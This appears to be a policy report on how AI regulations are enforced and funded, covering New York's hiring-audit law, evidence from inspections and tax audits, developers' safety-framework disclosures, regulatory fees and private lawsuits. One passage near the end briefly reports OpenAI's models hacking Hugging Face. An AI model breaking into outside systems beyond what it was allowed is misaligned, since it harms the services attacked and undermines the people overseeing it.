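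Later counts of audits were not much higher. By September 2024, about 25 companies had filed audits and the city had brought no enforcement actions, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by November 2024. Only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies had a report. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications, but such software doesn't always score candidates, so that figure overstates how many the law might cover.

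The search took so long because the law requires employers to post audit results on their own websites, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no central collection. Some employers or auditors replaced the previous year's report with a new one at the same address, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved a copy. An official checking compliance would face the same work. Requiring every audit to be filed in a city database would cost the city little and spare its investigators much of this searching.

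Local Law 144 changed some employers' behavior even without enforcement. Columbia News Service reports that some New York employers avoided hiring algorithms altogether. The law's sponsors had instead wanted employers to have the tools audited and make the results public.

#### What an audit contains

A bias audit reports an impact ratio for each sex and racial group. For a tool that picks candidates, this is

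impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

In the reports that Wright and colleagues found, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. This could mean that the tools are fair, or that employers with bad results are more likely to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. Missing data could also hide problems. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, a ratio of 0.9, along with ten of another 40 applicants who didn't state their sex. In the worst case, those ten were all men and the 30 who failed were all women, so the true rates would be 60 of 110 men and 45 of 130 women,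 a ratio of 0.63. Gerchick and colleagues found that, after allowing for missing data, the ratios for tools in published audits could often fall below 0.8.

Perfect enforcement of Local Law 144 would guarantee only that employers measure bias in their hiring tools and disclose the results. Even with a much larger budget, the city could not use the law to stop an employer from using a biased tool.

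### What the State Comptroller found

The New York State Comptroller audited the DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. Most of the detail here comes from *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that sells bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

The DCWP relied on complaints and rarely looked for violations on its own, though the law allows it to. The auditors therefore tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's information line. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the test calls were misrouted. Operators often sent the caller to another agency, and one told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The city didn't record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools.

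The DCWP received few real complaints. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, gives the only available count, which is two in two years. The DCWP had not tried to find out why there were so few. One likely reason is that applicants learn about a tool from the notice the law requires, so when an employer illegally gives no notice, they don't know they have anything to complain about. Complaints are much more useful to the FTC, because someone who has paid thousands of dollars for a worthless "AI-powered" shop can tell that it is worthless.

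The auditors also checked the DCWP's review of 32 companies. The DCWP had found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and how the companies posted the results. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so the sample contained the employers most likely to be trying to comply. Neither the DCWP nor the auditors systematically examined the much larger group that had published nothing.

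These figures give a rough idea of the chance that a violation leads to a penalty. It is

p = a × r × d

where a is the chance that somebody complains, r the chance that the complaint reaches the right office and d the chance that the office recognises the violation. The test calls suggest that r was about 0.25. If all 17 potential violations were real and the DCWP's one case was among them, d was about 0.06. Even if somebody was certain to make one call about every violation, p would be about 1.5%, which is less than the 3.7% needed to make a $20,000 audit worthwhile. Five separate callers would raise it to about 4.5%. The estimate is crude, since 12 test calls are a small sample and some of the 17 might not stand up in a hearing. But with two complaints in two years, a was so low that the true chance must have been near zero.

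#### The DCWP's reply

The DCWP answered that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, staff training, proper tracking of complaints, better reviews of audits, and checks that employers renew their audits every year. It also agreed to interview employers, ask for demonstrations of their tools, and consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation.

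The agency declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations the auditors had identified, though it might look into some of them. A shortage of staff could explain why it would not search for violations, but is a weaker excuse for not fully investigating those 17, because the auditors had already found them.

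The law firm DLA Piper and the vendor behind the blog post both told employers in 2026 to expect stricter enforcement, but both sell help with compliance. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. Illinois has a more substantive rule. Since 1 January 2026, its Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory use of it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

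### Too little money, or a law that employers could opt out of?

The DCWP blames a lack of resources, and an agency with no staff to spare will miss violations. But several of its failures would have cost little to avoid, such as not teaching 311 operators where to send complaints. The Office of Technology and Innovation already employed people who could have helped judge the audits, and the DCWP hardly used them.

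The timing also counts against underfunding as the main cause of the missing audits. The lawyers' clients put their audits aside after the final rules of April 2023, before enforcement began in July, so they had not yet seen how weak it would be. They might have guessed, and a lawyer whose clients feared an investigation might have advised them to do the audit anyway. But in the lawyers' account, employers changed their behaviour after a definition changed, while budgets stayed the same.

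The two explanations also overlap. To penalise an employer that has published no audit, the DCWP must first prove that the tool's score outweighed everything else in the hiring decision, which takes interviews and a demonstration of the tool. The narrow definition therefore reduces the number of employers covered and makes each case against the remaining ones more expensive, so doubling the agency's staff would help less than it hoped.

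An inexpensive test could distinguish between the explanations. The DCWP could pick 50 employers at random from those that use scoring software and have published nothing, and find out how their recruiters use the scores. If most recruiters weigh the score lightly, the law is narrow, and more money would change little. If most reject whoever the software ranks lowest, employers have been misapplying the definition, and the city needs investigators. The agency declined to look for violations this way, so the question remains open. On the present evidence, most of the missing audits are missing because employers decide for themselves whether the definition covers them, while poor management and limited resources explain why the DCWP missed so many problems in the audits employers published.

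Colorado faces a similar choice over the phrase "materially influence" in SB 26-189, though the law's duty to explain adverse decisions should give more people a reason to complain. If the attorney general's rule lets employers conclude that the law does not apply when a person glances at the score, few complaints will arrive and Colorado will easily absorb them as planned.

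## What inspection and audit studies show about enforcement spending

We can't tell from New York City's record how many more employers would have complied if the DCWP had had twice the staff. The records of the FTC and Europe's data protection authorities have the same weakness. Agencies tend to get money where there are more problems and to watch firms they already suspect, so simply comparing compliance at different levels of enforcement can make enforcement look useless or even harmful.

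Researchers can avoid this problem when an agency chooses which firms to visit by lottery, or when its activity changes for reasons unrelated to how a particular firm behaves. The most useful studies come from workplace safety, water pollution and income tax.

### Safety inspections by lottery

California's workplace safety inspectors picked some firms in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that weren't picked, using records from 1996 to 2006. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. Sales, employment and firms' chances of survival didn't detectably change.

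The U.S. Department of Labor rates this evidence only "moderate" in a review with the same title as the study. The researchers did not have the list from which inspectors drew names, so they built a comparison group from firms in the same industries and regions. Because inspectors had some discretion, some of those firms may have been drawn but not inspected.

The same researchers later studied a true lottery, which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used between 2001 and 2010 to choose which of many highly dangerous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the study, reports on 13,251 of these workplaces, mostly factories, transport firms, warehouses and nursing homes. Those the lottery picked had 3% fewer serious injuries than the others in the year of the lottery and the next three. OSHA inspected only about 80% of the workplaces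 picked, and among these the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates a larger effect of 2.4 fewer serious injuries (9%) per inspection over five years. The estimates probably differ partly because OSHA later inspected about a quarter of the workplaces not chosen in the lottery, so a simple comparison understates the effect. Each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or between $1,400 and $4,250 per serious injury prevented.

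These trials measure specific deterrence, the effect on a firm of its own inspection. They can't measure general deterrence, the effect on firms that the agency doesn't visit. Every workplace in the lottery could have known that OSHA might inspect it, so any extra care this caused was the same in both groups. General deterrence matters more to an agency that can reach only one deployer in 800 each year, as an EU authority with 25 staff might.

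### When a neighbouring mill pays a fine

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, looked for general deterrence among 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. The mills had to report their own discharges every month, so the researchers could see violations whether or not an inspector had visited. The mills committed 423 violations, and regulators issued 24 fines. The fines averaged $48,000 each, which works out to about $2,700 per violation.

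In the year after a fine, the chance of a violation fell by about 64% across all the mills under the same regulator, and it was still 27% lower in the second year. The fined mill improved hardly more than the others. The percentages are large partly because violations were rare. A typical regulator recorded about two a year among these mills, so a fine prevented roughly two violations over two years, though probably more in the states with the worst records.

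Whether a fine was imposed mattered much more than its size. A fine 1% larger reduced violations by about 0.11%, which implies that doubling it would cut them by around 7%. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect. An additional inspection reduced violations, but by much less than an additional fine. This finding covers only inspections added at mills that already had more than one a year and also reported on themselves, so it doesn't show that inspections are worthless.

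The result on orders and notices is a concern for Colorado, whose attorney general must usually send a notice before suing. In Nyborg and Telle's model, warnings work because the regulator prosecutes firms that ignore them. The mills had less reason to take a formal order seriously, because their regulators imposed only one fine for every 18 violations.

Regulators chose when to fine, so this evidence is weaker than it would be if fines had been assigned at random. A state that imposes a fine may also be getting tougher in other ways. Fines tend to follow periods of frequent violations, which might have ended anyway, although the average fine came more than five months after the violation. Only eight regulators imposed any fines for these discharges, so the result depends on a few events. The mills might have filed false reports, but the violations they reported didn't noticeably rise or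 fall when an inspector was present.

The study also shows that a naive comparison can mislead. Mills that had received a formal order appeared significantly more likely to violate their permits afterwards, but this effect disappeared once the researchers corrected for regulators' focus on the worst mills. A comparison of Europe's data protection authorities by budget has the same problem but lacks such a correction.

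### Tax audits and the years that follow

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps records of what each audit costs and what it brings in. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, used these records to work out what an extra dollar of audit spending yields. It yields more than $12 when spent on taxpayers in the top tenth by income, and $5 when spent on those below the median.

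Most of that money comes from the extra tax people pay in the years after an audit. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2025) report that each dollar spent on audits for tax years 2010 to 2014 initially raised $2.17 on average. To measure later effects, the researchers used audits of taxpayers whom the IRS had selected at random. These taxpayers paid more tax in later years, and the extra revenue was at least three times what the audits had initially raised. An agency that counts only what its cases bring in directly would therefore miss at least three-quarters of the return.

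The IRS also cut its audits by 40% between the tax years 2010 and 2014. Boning and colleagues used the cut to estimate that the lost audits would have returned more per dollar than the average audit. They would have raised about as much revenue but cost less, because the IRS had already paid much of the cost of auditing as fixed costs. Cutting an agency's cases therefore saves less than the average cost per case suggests.

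Audits of rich taxpayers require higher-paid staff, but Hendren told the Harvard Gazette (2023) that the extra revenue more than covers the extra cost. An agency that judged its auditors by cases closed per dollar spent would move them to simpler returns and lose revenue.

Only some of this evidence applies to AI enforcement. A tax return contains figures that an auditor can correct, and the IRS knows who has filed one. Recovered tax is also much easier to measure than prevented discrimination. The deterrent effect is again specific to the people audited, so the study doesn't show whether an audit makes their neighbours more honest.

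### Weaker results in the wider literature

Evidence from these three fields may overstate how well enforcement works. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) reviewed 265 studies of legal measures against corporate offences of all kinds, from pollution to price-fixing. They calculated 25 average effects for different measures and types of study. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant and none was strong. Penalties alone had no consistent effect. Studies with experiments or statistical controls generally found less deterrence than studies without them.

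Combinations of several kinds of measure did better. Their correlation with compliance at company level was 0.11, which was statistically significant but accounts for only about 1% of the variation between companies. The studies behind this figure also compared firms at one point in time, so they can't show that enforcement came first. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), the same group's later analysis of 58 studies, again found that only combinations worked consistently. Regulatory policy, which includes inspections, was the only single measure with a significant effect on companies, and that effect varied with the type of study.

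In Shimshack and Ward's study, a fine cut violations by two-thirds at paper mills, but across the literature penalties have almost no average effect. Their result suggests that this may be partly because every firm in a state reacts to a fine, in which case comparing the fined firm with its neighbours will show hardly any difference even though the fine worked. This can't be the whole explanation, because the review included a handful of studies that compared whole areas, which ought to pick up such an effect, and they also averaged close to zero. The more cautious reading is that fines deter violations in some settings, and that the paper industry, with its monthly reports, was a favourable one.

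### Why a budget is a poor guide to compliance

These studies measured things that an agency's budget may or may not buy, not the effect of the total budget. The review by Simpson and colleagues doesn't isolate that effect either, because its "regulatory policy" category combines inspections, agency resources and deregulation. Ganglmair and colleagues did compare budgets across German states and found at most a faint effect on privacy policies.

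Firms that are rarely inspected tend to improve after an inspection. Among mills already inspected every year, a recent fine somewhere in the state predicts improvement much better than another inspection does. Expert staff increase the return on enforcement spending in complicated cases, such as audits of rich taxpayers. The size of the fine made little difference at the mills, as long as it was large enough for them to notice. The AI laws cover much bigger companies, which might not notice fines of the same size.

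The choice of targets can matter as much as any of these. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection was likely to prevent the most. Inspecting the workplaces with the highest expected number of injuries would have done nearly as well.

Suppose an agency has a budget of 10, spends 6 on fixed tasks, and chooses its cases so well that each remaining unit prevents two violations, for a total of eight. A second agency has a budget of 12 and the same fixed tasks, but it picks cases at random and prevents one violation per remaining unit, for a total of six. Someone who saw only the budgets would wrongly expect the second agency to prevent more violations.

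The budget still sets a limit, since an agency that can't afford a single case can't make an example of anyone. The second premise of the underfunding argument, that budgets determine how much enforcement happens, is therefore most plausible when budgets are very small. Going from no cases to one may change a whole industry's expectations, while going from 20 to 25 may change very little.

### A few developers and many deployers

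The mills reacted to each other's fines under conditions that only partly hold for AI regulation. The regulator learned of violations from the mills' own monthly reports. Each mill's permit set a numerical limit, so its managers could tell whether they were complying. The mills in a state were also all in one industry, where news of a fine probably spread quickly.

Frontier developers easily meet the last condition. There are only a few of them, they are rich and closely watched, and their lawyers would hear of a first penalty under SB 53 within hours. If general deterrence works as it did among the mills, whether the staff in California's eight new positions ever bring a case matters more than how many cases they can handle. Gray and Shadbegian found that mills owned by larger firms reacted less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. If large AI companies resemble large paper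 companies, this also favours a well-chosen case over frequent inspections.

Deployers are harder to reach. The OSHA trial suggests that a cheap visit can improve safety at an ordinary firm, but OSHA could choose workplaces at random only because it knew which ones existed and how many injuries each had. New York's DCWP has no list of the employers that use hiring algorithms. Inspectors also can't spot bias by looking at a screen, the way they can spot an unguarded machine. News of a fine may reach deployers through their law firms, though nobody has measured whether it does.

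How easily an official can check a duty also matters, as the German privacy policies suggested. The table shows what an enforcer would need for each combination of ease of checking and number of firms.

| | Anyone can check | Checking needs inside information |
|---|---|---|
| A few large developers | Publishing a safety framework: one official with a web browser | Testing a model adequately: a few expensive specialists and legal access to the company |
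| Thousands of deployers | Telling applicants about an automated tool: a list of firms, and software to search their websites | Giving a rejected applicant a genuine human review: complaints, random visits and many investigators |

Funding matters least in the top left corner and most in the bottom right, where some of the main duties in SB 26-189 fall. In the top right, a small budget can be enough if it pays for the right people.

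### What AI developers have disclosed so far

A legal duty may need an enforcer even when anyone can check whether companies comply. Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of the data used to train each new general-purpose model. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports an exhaustive search that found five summaries by 12 January 2026. None came from a major developer, although many of these companies had released updated models.

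By contrast, German firms rewrote their privacy policies in the same quarter that the GDPR began to apply. One possible reason is that data protection authorities could impose fines from the first day, while the Commission could not yet fine a model developer. But the German firms also had two years to prepare, whereas the AI Office published its template for the summaries only nine days before the duty began, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Repeating the search now that the Commission can impose fines would be an easy way to test these explanations.

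Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of the frameworks of the 12 developers that have one and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions. Zhu then checked whether the developer's own account of each revision, such as a changelog or blog post, identified what had changed.

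For eight of the 12 revisions, the developer gave an account of what had changed. Readers could not fully identify 64% of the material changes from these accounts. That figure falls to 30% without the changes where the account named only a general class of commitment. The accounts left 70% of the weakenings unidentified, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Across all 12 revisions, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up research once used a doubling of the pace as an illustration. A later version dropped that figure, while the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

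The law's effect isn't visible yet. The share of unidentified changes was 60% across three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% across five afterwards, but these are too few revisions to show a trend. The study also relies on AI models for much of the coding, and no other person coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether an account fully or only partly announced a change, though these disagreements changed the main percentages by only a few points.

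xAI's framework of June 2026 changed 44 commitments, and Zhu found no account of the revision, a gap an official could notice without any coding. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law, and the statute doesn't define a "material modification", but the attorney general's staff could raise the question with a single letter. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each change and its direction, so that the company would do the comparison that would otherwise take an official hours. Anthropic already publishes a marked-up copy for most of its revisions, though it didn't for its largest one.

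#### Did the developer do what it promised?

California's SB 53 relies on companies to design and disclose their own safety practices and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on the law's implementation. Verification is harder than disclosure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria and gave them low marks. It found many commitments too vague for an outsider to determine whether the company had kept them.

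In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". More inspectors would not have settled the dispute, because they would have been reading the same public document. Settling it would take a lawyer to argue what the wording meant and a specialist to establish which safeguards OpenAI had in place at release.

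Claims about training data are harder still to check. California's AB 2013 requires generative AI developers to post summaries of the data they used. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that testing a model tells outsiders little about whether its summary is true, because a model can learn from a text without reproducing it. Testing also can't show whether people consented to the use of their data. Shen and colleagues expect that regulators may have to depend on complaints from consumers, data workers or suppliers who know that a summary is false.

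Nobody has yet measured across companies whether developers follow their own frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside assessments remain limited because most frameworks are recent, little information is public, and no standard external audits exist. Broader measures of openness don't suggest that companies are volunteering more information. The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which rates major AI companies on what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, close to its 2023 level of 37. The index covers much more than any law requires, and its scores partly reflect willingness to take part, since companies that help prepare their own reports score considerably higher.

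Some failures fall outside a law's scope. The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models didn't trigger SB 53's reporting rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. More staff at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, would not have given it the right to a report on the hack.

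## Fees, retained penalties and private lawsuits as substitutes for agency budgets

California's state budget pays the officials who read developers' reports under SB 53. New York's RAISE Act requires much the same reports but charges the largest developers for the cost of handling them. If such charges work, the underfunding argument's fourth premise, that nothing substitutes for public money, is wrong or at least too strong.

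### New York sends developers the bill

Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts and paid its share of the cost of administering the act. The Department of Financial Services divides "all direct and indirect costs" among these developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report safety incidents but don't pay, so the large developers cover the cost of reading those reports too.

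The shares must be "pro rata", but the act doesn't define the proportion. A developer earning $20 billion would pay 40 times as much as one earning $500 million if shares were proportional to revenue, but the same amount if shares were equal.

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) collects the money. According to the New York State Senate's *SFY 2026-27 Adopted Budget Report*, the governor wanted $21.2 million for it in the 2026–27 budget, and the legislature approved $10.4 million. That is almost four times what California gives its two main agencies for SB 53, but DIGIT has a wider job. At the *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* (2026), Kaitlin Asrow, who runs the Department of Financial Services, described it as a central body for digital safety and technology governance. Legislators also dropped the governor's plan to regulate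 data brokers, which might explain part of the cut.

The RAISE Act charge can cover only the act's own cost, so the first year's charges should total at most about $10.4 million. Split equally among ten developers, that would be $1.04 million each, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that has to pay.

Fee funding does not by itself protect an agency from budget cuts, because the agency needs an appropriation to spend fee income just as it does to spend taxes. New York legislators halved DIGIT's budget even though the state could have passed much of the cost on to the companies. The fees that the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) collects from exchanges usually exceed its whole appropriation, according to Chief Investment Officer's *Proposed Federal Budget for Fiscal 2027 Would Cut Staff, Funds for SEC*, but the proposed 2027 budget would still shrink the agency.

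#### What happens to a developer that doesn't pay

After a hearing, DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information in it, plus any charges the developer owes. The clause ties the daily penalty to the missing or false statement, and for an unpaid bill it adds only "an amount equal to the assessments owed". It therefore doesn't clearly support Davis Polk's view that the daily penalty also applies to late payment.

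On Davis Polk's reading, a developer that withheld a $1.04 million share for a year would owe another $365,000. On the narrower reading, it would owe little more than the original bill. Neither sum would trouble a company with billions in revenue. The law also bans developers from operating without paying, but the provision that lets the attorney general seek penalties of $1 million to $3 million doesn't mention unpaid charges. Most developers will probably pay anyway, because a public fight over a safety law would hurt them more than a $1 million charge.

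#### Two new units

DIGIT made its first full-time hire in September 2026, a little over three months before the act takes effect. The new deputy director, Marc Gilman, used to run compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). At the $244,000 per position that California's Department of Justice requested, $10.4 million would pay for about 42 people, so in its first year DIGIT is more likely to have trouble finding staff than paying them.

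On 17 November the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a second unit, ASSET, which will bring the court cases. It will also enforce laws on chatbots and intimate images and lend technical experts to other investigations, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DIGIT had opened its registration portal a week earlier and that ASSET was still hiring. Neither article gives a budget for ASSET.

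The charge on developers pays for "administering" the act, which probably doesn't include the attorney general's lawsuits. If so, the companies will cover the fixed cost F in the formula C = F + N × s × c, and ASSET's lawyers will compete for ordinary state money. The charge would still help, because the state would no longer have to cut cases to keep the reporting system running when budgets shrink.

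### Supervisory fees in Europe

The EU and Britain have charged for supervision on a larger scale.

| Scheme | Who pays | Basis of the charge |
|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | "Pro rata" |
| EU, Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Number of EU users, up to 0.05% of worldwide net income |
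| Britain, Online Safety Act | Online services with at least £250 million in qualifying worldwide revenue, with an exemption for those earning little in Britain | A percentage of that revenue |
| Britain, data protection | Most organisations that handle personal data | £52, £78 or £3,763 a year, depending on size |

The European Commission estimates each year what it will cost to supervise the large platforms and divides the total among them. Each platform's share is capped at a percentage of its profit, so one that makes no profit pays nothing, however many users it has. Meta complained that this left profitable companies to pay for the others, and both Meta and TikTok sued.

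On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set the two companies' first fees. The Commission had included its method for counting users in those decisions, but the judges held that it belonged in a delegated act, a type of secondary law that the European Parliament and national governments can block. The court did not object to the fee itself, and it kept the decisions in force for up to a year while the Commission corrected the procedure.

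So the companies won on a technicality, and the Commission kept receiving the money. But its lawyers had to spend time defending its income as well as its cases, and developers could bring a similar challenge in New York, where the law leaves "pro rata" undefined. DIGIT could make such a challenge harder by using its rulemaking power to adopt a formula. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes that power as broad and contrasts it with California's law.

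Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, had to enforce the Online Safety Act before any fees arrived. It paid for the early years with money it receives for radio spectrum licences, and will recover those costs from online services later. AI regulators have the same timing problem because they must write rules and build portals before they can collect fees. A government that wants to rely on fees therefore has to lend the agency money to cover its first few years.

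The UK data protection fee is a better model for laws with thousands of deployers. More than a million organisations pay it, and it funds the data protection work of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Each payment is too small to be worth contesting in court. If Colorado charged 10,000 deployers $100 a year each, it would raise $1 million, more than 20 times what it appropriated to enforce SB 26-189.

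A fee also produces a list of the firms that owe it, which New York City lacks for employers that use hiring algorithms. Such a list will have gaps, because the firms most likely to break the law are also the most likely to skip registration. An inspector can still look for missing firms by comparing the list with, say, the customer list of a company that sells hiring software. DIGIT must publish its list of registered developers, so competitors and journalists can also spot missing names.

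### When the regulator depends on those who pay

A regulator funded by fees may go easy on its largest payers. The standard example is the US Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by charges on the savings banks it supervised. Washington Mutual supplied 12% to 15% of its revenue. A US Senate investigation found that the office's examiners had logged more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank in the years before it failed in 2008, but that the office had not forced the bank to fix them. Congress abolished the office two years later.

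Those banks had unusual leverage because a savings bank could change its legal form and move to another regulator, taking its fees with it. Frontier developers can't switch from DIGIT to another regulator. They could stop offering their models in New York, but that would cost them far more than the fee.

New York's experience is more encouraging. The Department of Financial Services has long charged the banks and insurers it supervises, and Asrow told legislators that it tripled its virtual currency team and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions over her four years in charge of that work. She was defending her department's budget, but the fines suggest that the industry had not captured its regulator. The risk of capture probably depends most on whether companies can withhold their fees or take them to another regulator.

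Fee income can also shrink for reasons unrelated to the workload. A fee on gun sales supplies the main special fund for California's firearms bureau, so the fund's income rises and falls with the number of guns sold. The state expected the fund to take in $33.5 million in 2025–26 and spend $36.7 million. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review warned in March 2025 that the fund might be insolvent by 2027–28. The bureau's budget had doubled in a decade, from $30.2 million to $62.1 million, and general taxes paid a growing share. The state's independent budget analysts noted that gun fees could legally cover some of the new costs, but that the funds probably didn't have enough money to do so.

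Frontier AI has far fewer companies to charge than the gun trade. If ten developers shared the cost equally and two dropped out, the other eight would each pay 25% more. New York's fee is based on the cost of the work, so the state would lose money only if the remaining companies refused to pay.

### Money that voters put out of reach

California's voters tried to protect the California Privacy Protection Agency's budget from the legislature. Proposition 24, which they passed in November 2020, created the agency and set its funding at $5 million in the first budget year and $10 million in each later year, adjusted for the cost of living. Legislators may add to that amount. The agency has also collected fees from data brokers, who had to pay $6,600 each in 2025.

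The funding guarantee held, but enforcement was slow. The agency had to write its main rules by July 2022 and finished them in March 2023. A court then delayed their enforcement until an appeals court overruled it in February 2024. The first fine on a company other than a data broker came in March 2025, when Honda paid $632,500. The clothing retailer Todd Snyder paid $345,178 in May, and Tractor Supply, a chain of farm shops, paid $1.35 million in September.

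California's attorney general, who had no such guarantee, had already won $1.2 million from the cosmetics retailer Sephora under the same privacy law in 2022. The comparison favors the attorney general, whose office already had staff and courtroom experience while the agency was starting from nothing. But it supports the pattern in the Irish and New York records, where enforcers needed money to bring cases, but money didn't determine how soon they brought them.

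A fixed sum can also be too small and hard to change. Ten million dollars looked generous for enforcing one privacy law in 2020. If voters had written a fixed sum into an AI law that year, they would have chosen it two years before ChatGPT was released.

### Keeping the fines

An agency could also keep the penalties it collects. New York City and Long Island do this under the state's bottle-deposit law, which gives them 25% of the revenue from enforcing it. The 2026–27 budget extended that right until 2031. Britain's ICO has been able to keep up to £7.5 million a year from its fines since 2022, but only to cover agreed litigation costs.

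Penalties are a poor way to fund salaries because they arrive irregularly, late or not at all. An agency that relied on them would also lose its funding if it succeeded in making firms comply. If Ireland's Data Protection Commission could have kept all the fines it had collected by April 2026, they would have covered about eight months of its 2025 budget. The California Privacy Protection Agency's fines on Honda, Todd Snyder and Tractor Supply total $2.3 million, a fraction of one year's guaranteed funding.

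Retained penalties also change which cases are worth bringing. Suppose an agency keeps a share k of each fine f, wins with probability q, and spends c on the case. The case pays for itself when

k × q × f > c

If a case costs $231,000 in lawyers' salaries and the state always wins Colorado's maximum penalty of $20,000 per violation, a department that kept all the money would need at least 12 violations to break even. If it kept 25%, as New York City does with bottle deposits, it would need 47. A department watching its income would prefer a large employer with hundreds of rejected applicants to a small landlord who turned down three tenants because of a faulty score. That may be the right choice, since more people were harmed, but the department would make it for the wrong reason. It would also tend to prefer a quick cash settlement to a long case that forced a company to fix its software.

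The best evidence on these incentives comes from policing. American police can often keep part of the property they seize in drug cases. The economists Katherine Baicker and Mireille Jacobson (2007) found that police seized more when they could keep more, and that local governments responded by cutting police budgets. Such cuts are a serious problem for any substitute for appropriations, because if legislators subtract the new money from the old, the agency ends up with the same total and worse incentives. They could do the same with fees, though fee revenue doesn't depend on which cases the agency picks.

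### Illinois let people sue

Private lawsuits are the most complete substitute, since they can work without any enforcement agency. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect a fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan. The act leaves enforcement to private lawsuits rather than an agency. A person whose rights a company has violated can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose, plus legal fees. The state supreme court decided in 2019 that plaintiffs don't have to prove any harm beyond the violation itself.

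Texas passed a similar law in 2009 but left enforcement to its attorney general, so the two states make a rough natural experiment. Illinois users sued Facebook in 2015 over software that recognised faces in photographs, and a judge approved a $650 million settlement in 2021. Texas brought no case under its law until 2022, 13 years after passing it, when it sued the same company over the same feature. It settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion, more than twice the Illinois amount.

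Other Illinois settlements include $100 million from Google over its photo service. The railway BNSF lost the first jury trial under the law in 2022 and later settled for $75 million. Clearview AI, which built a face recognition database from photographs on the internet, couldn't afford to settle its class action in cash, so the class members got a 23% stake in the company.

#### Did companies behave differently?

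The clearest change came from a separate case that the American Civil Liberties Union brought against Clearview. In a 2022 settlement, the company agreed to stop selling its face database to most private businesses nationwide. Facebook shut down its face recognition system in November 2021 and deleted more than a billion face templates. It cited public concern and unclear regulation, and several governments were also pressing it, so the Illinois law was only part of the reason. Some companies avoided Illinois instead. Sony, for example, doesn't sell its robot dog Aibo there because the dog recognises faces.

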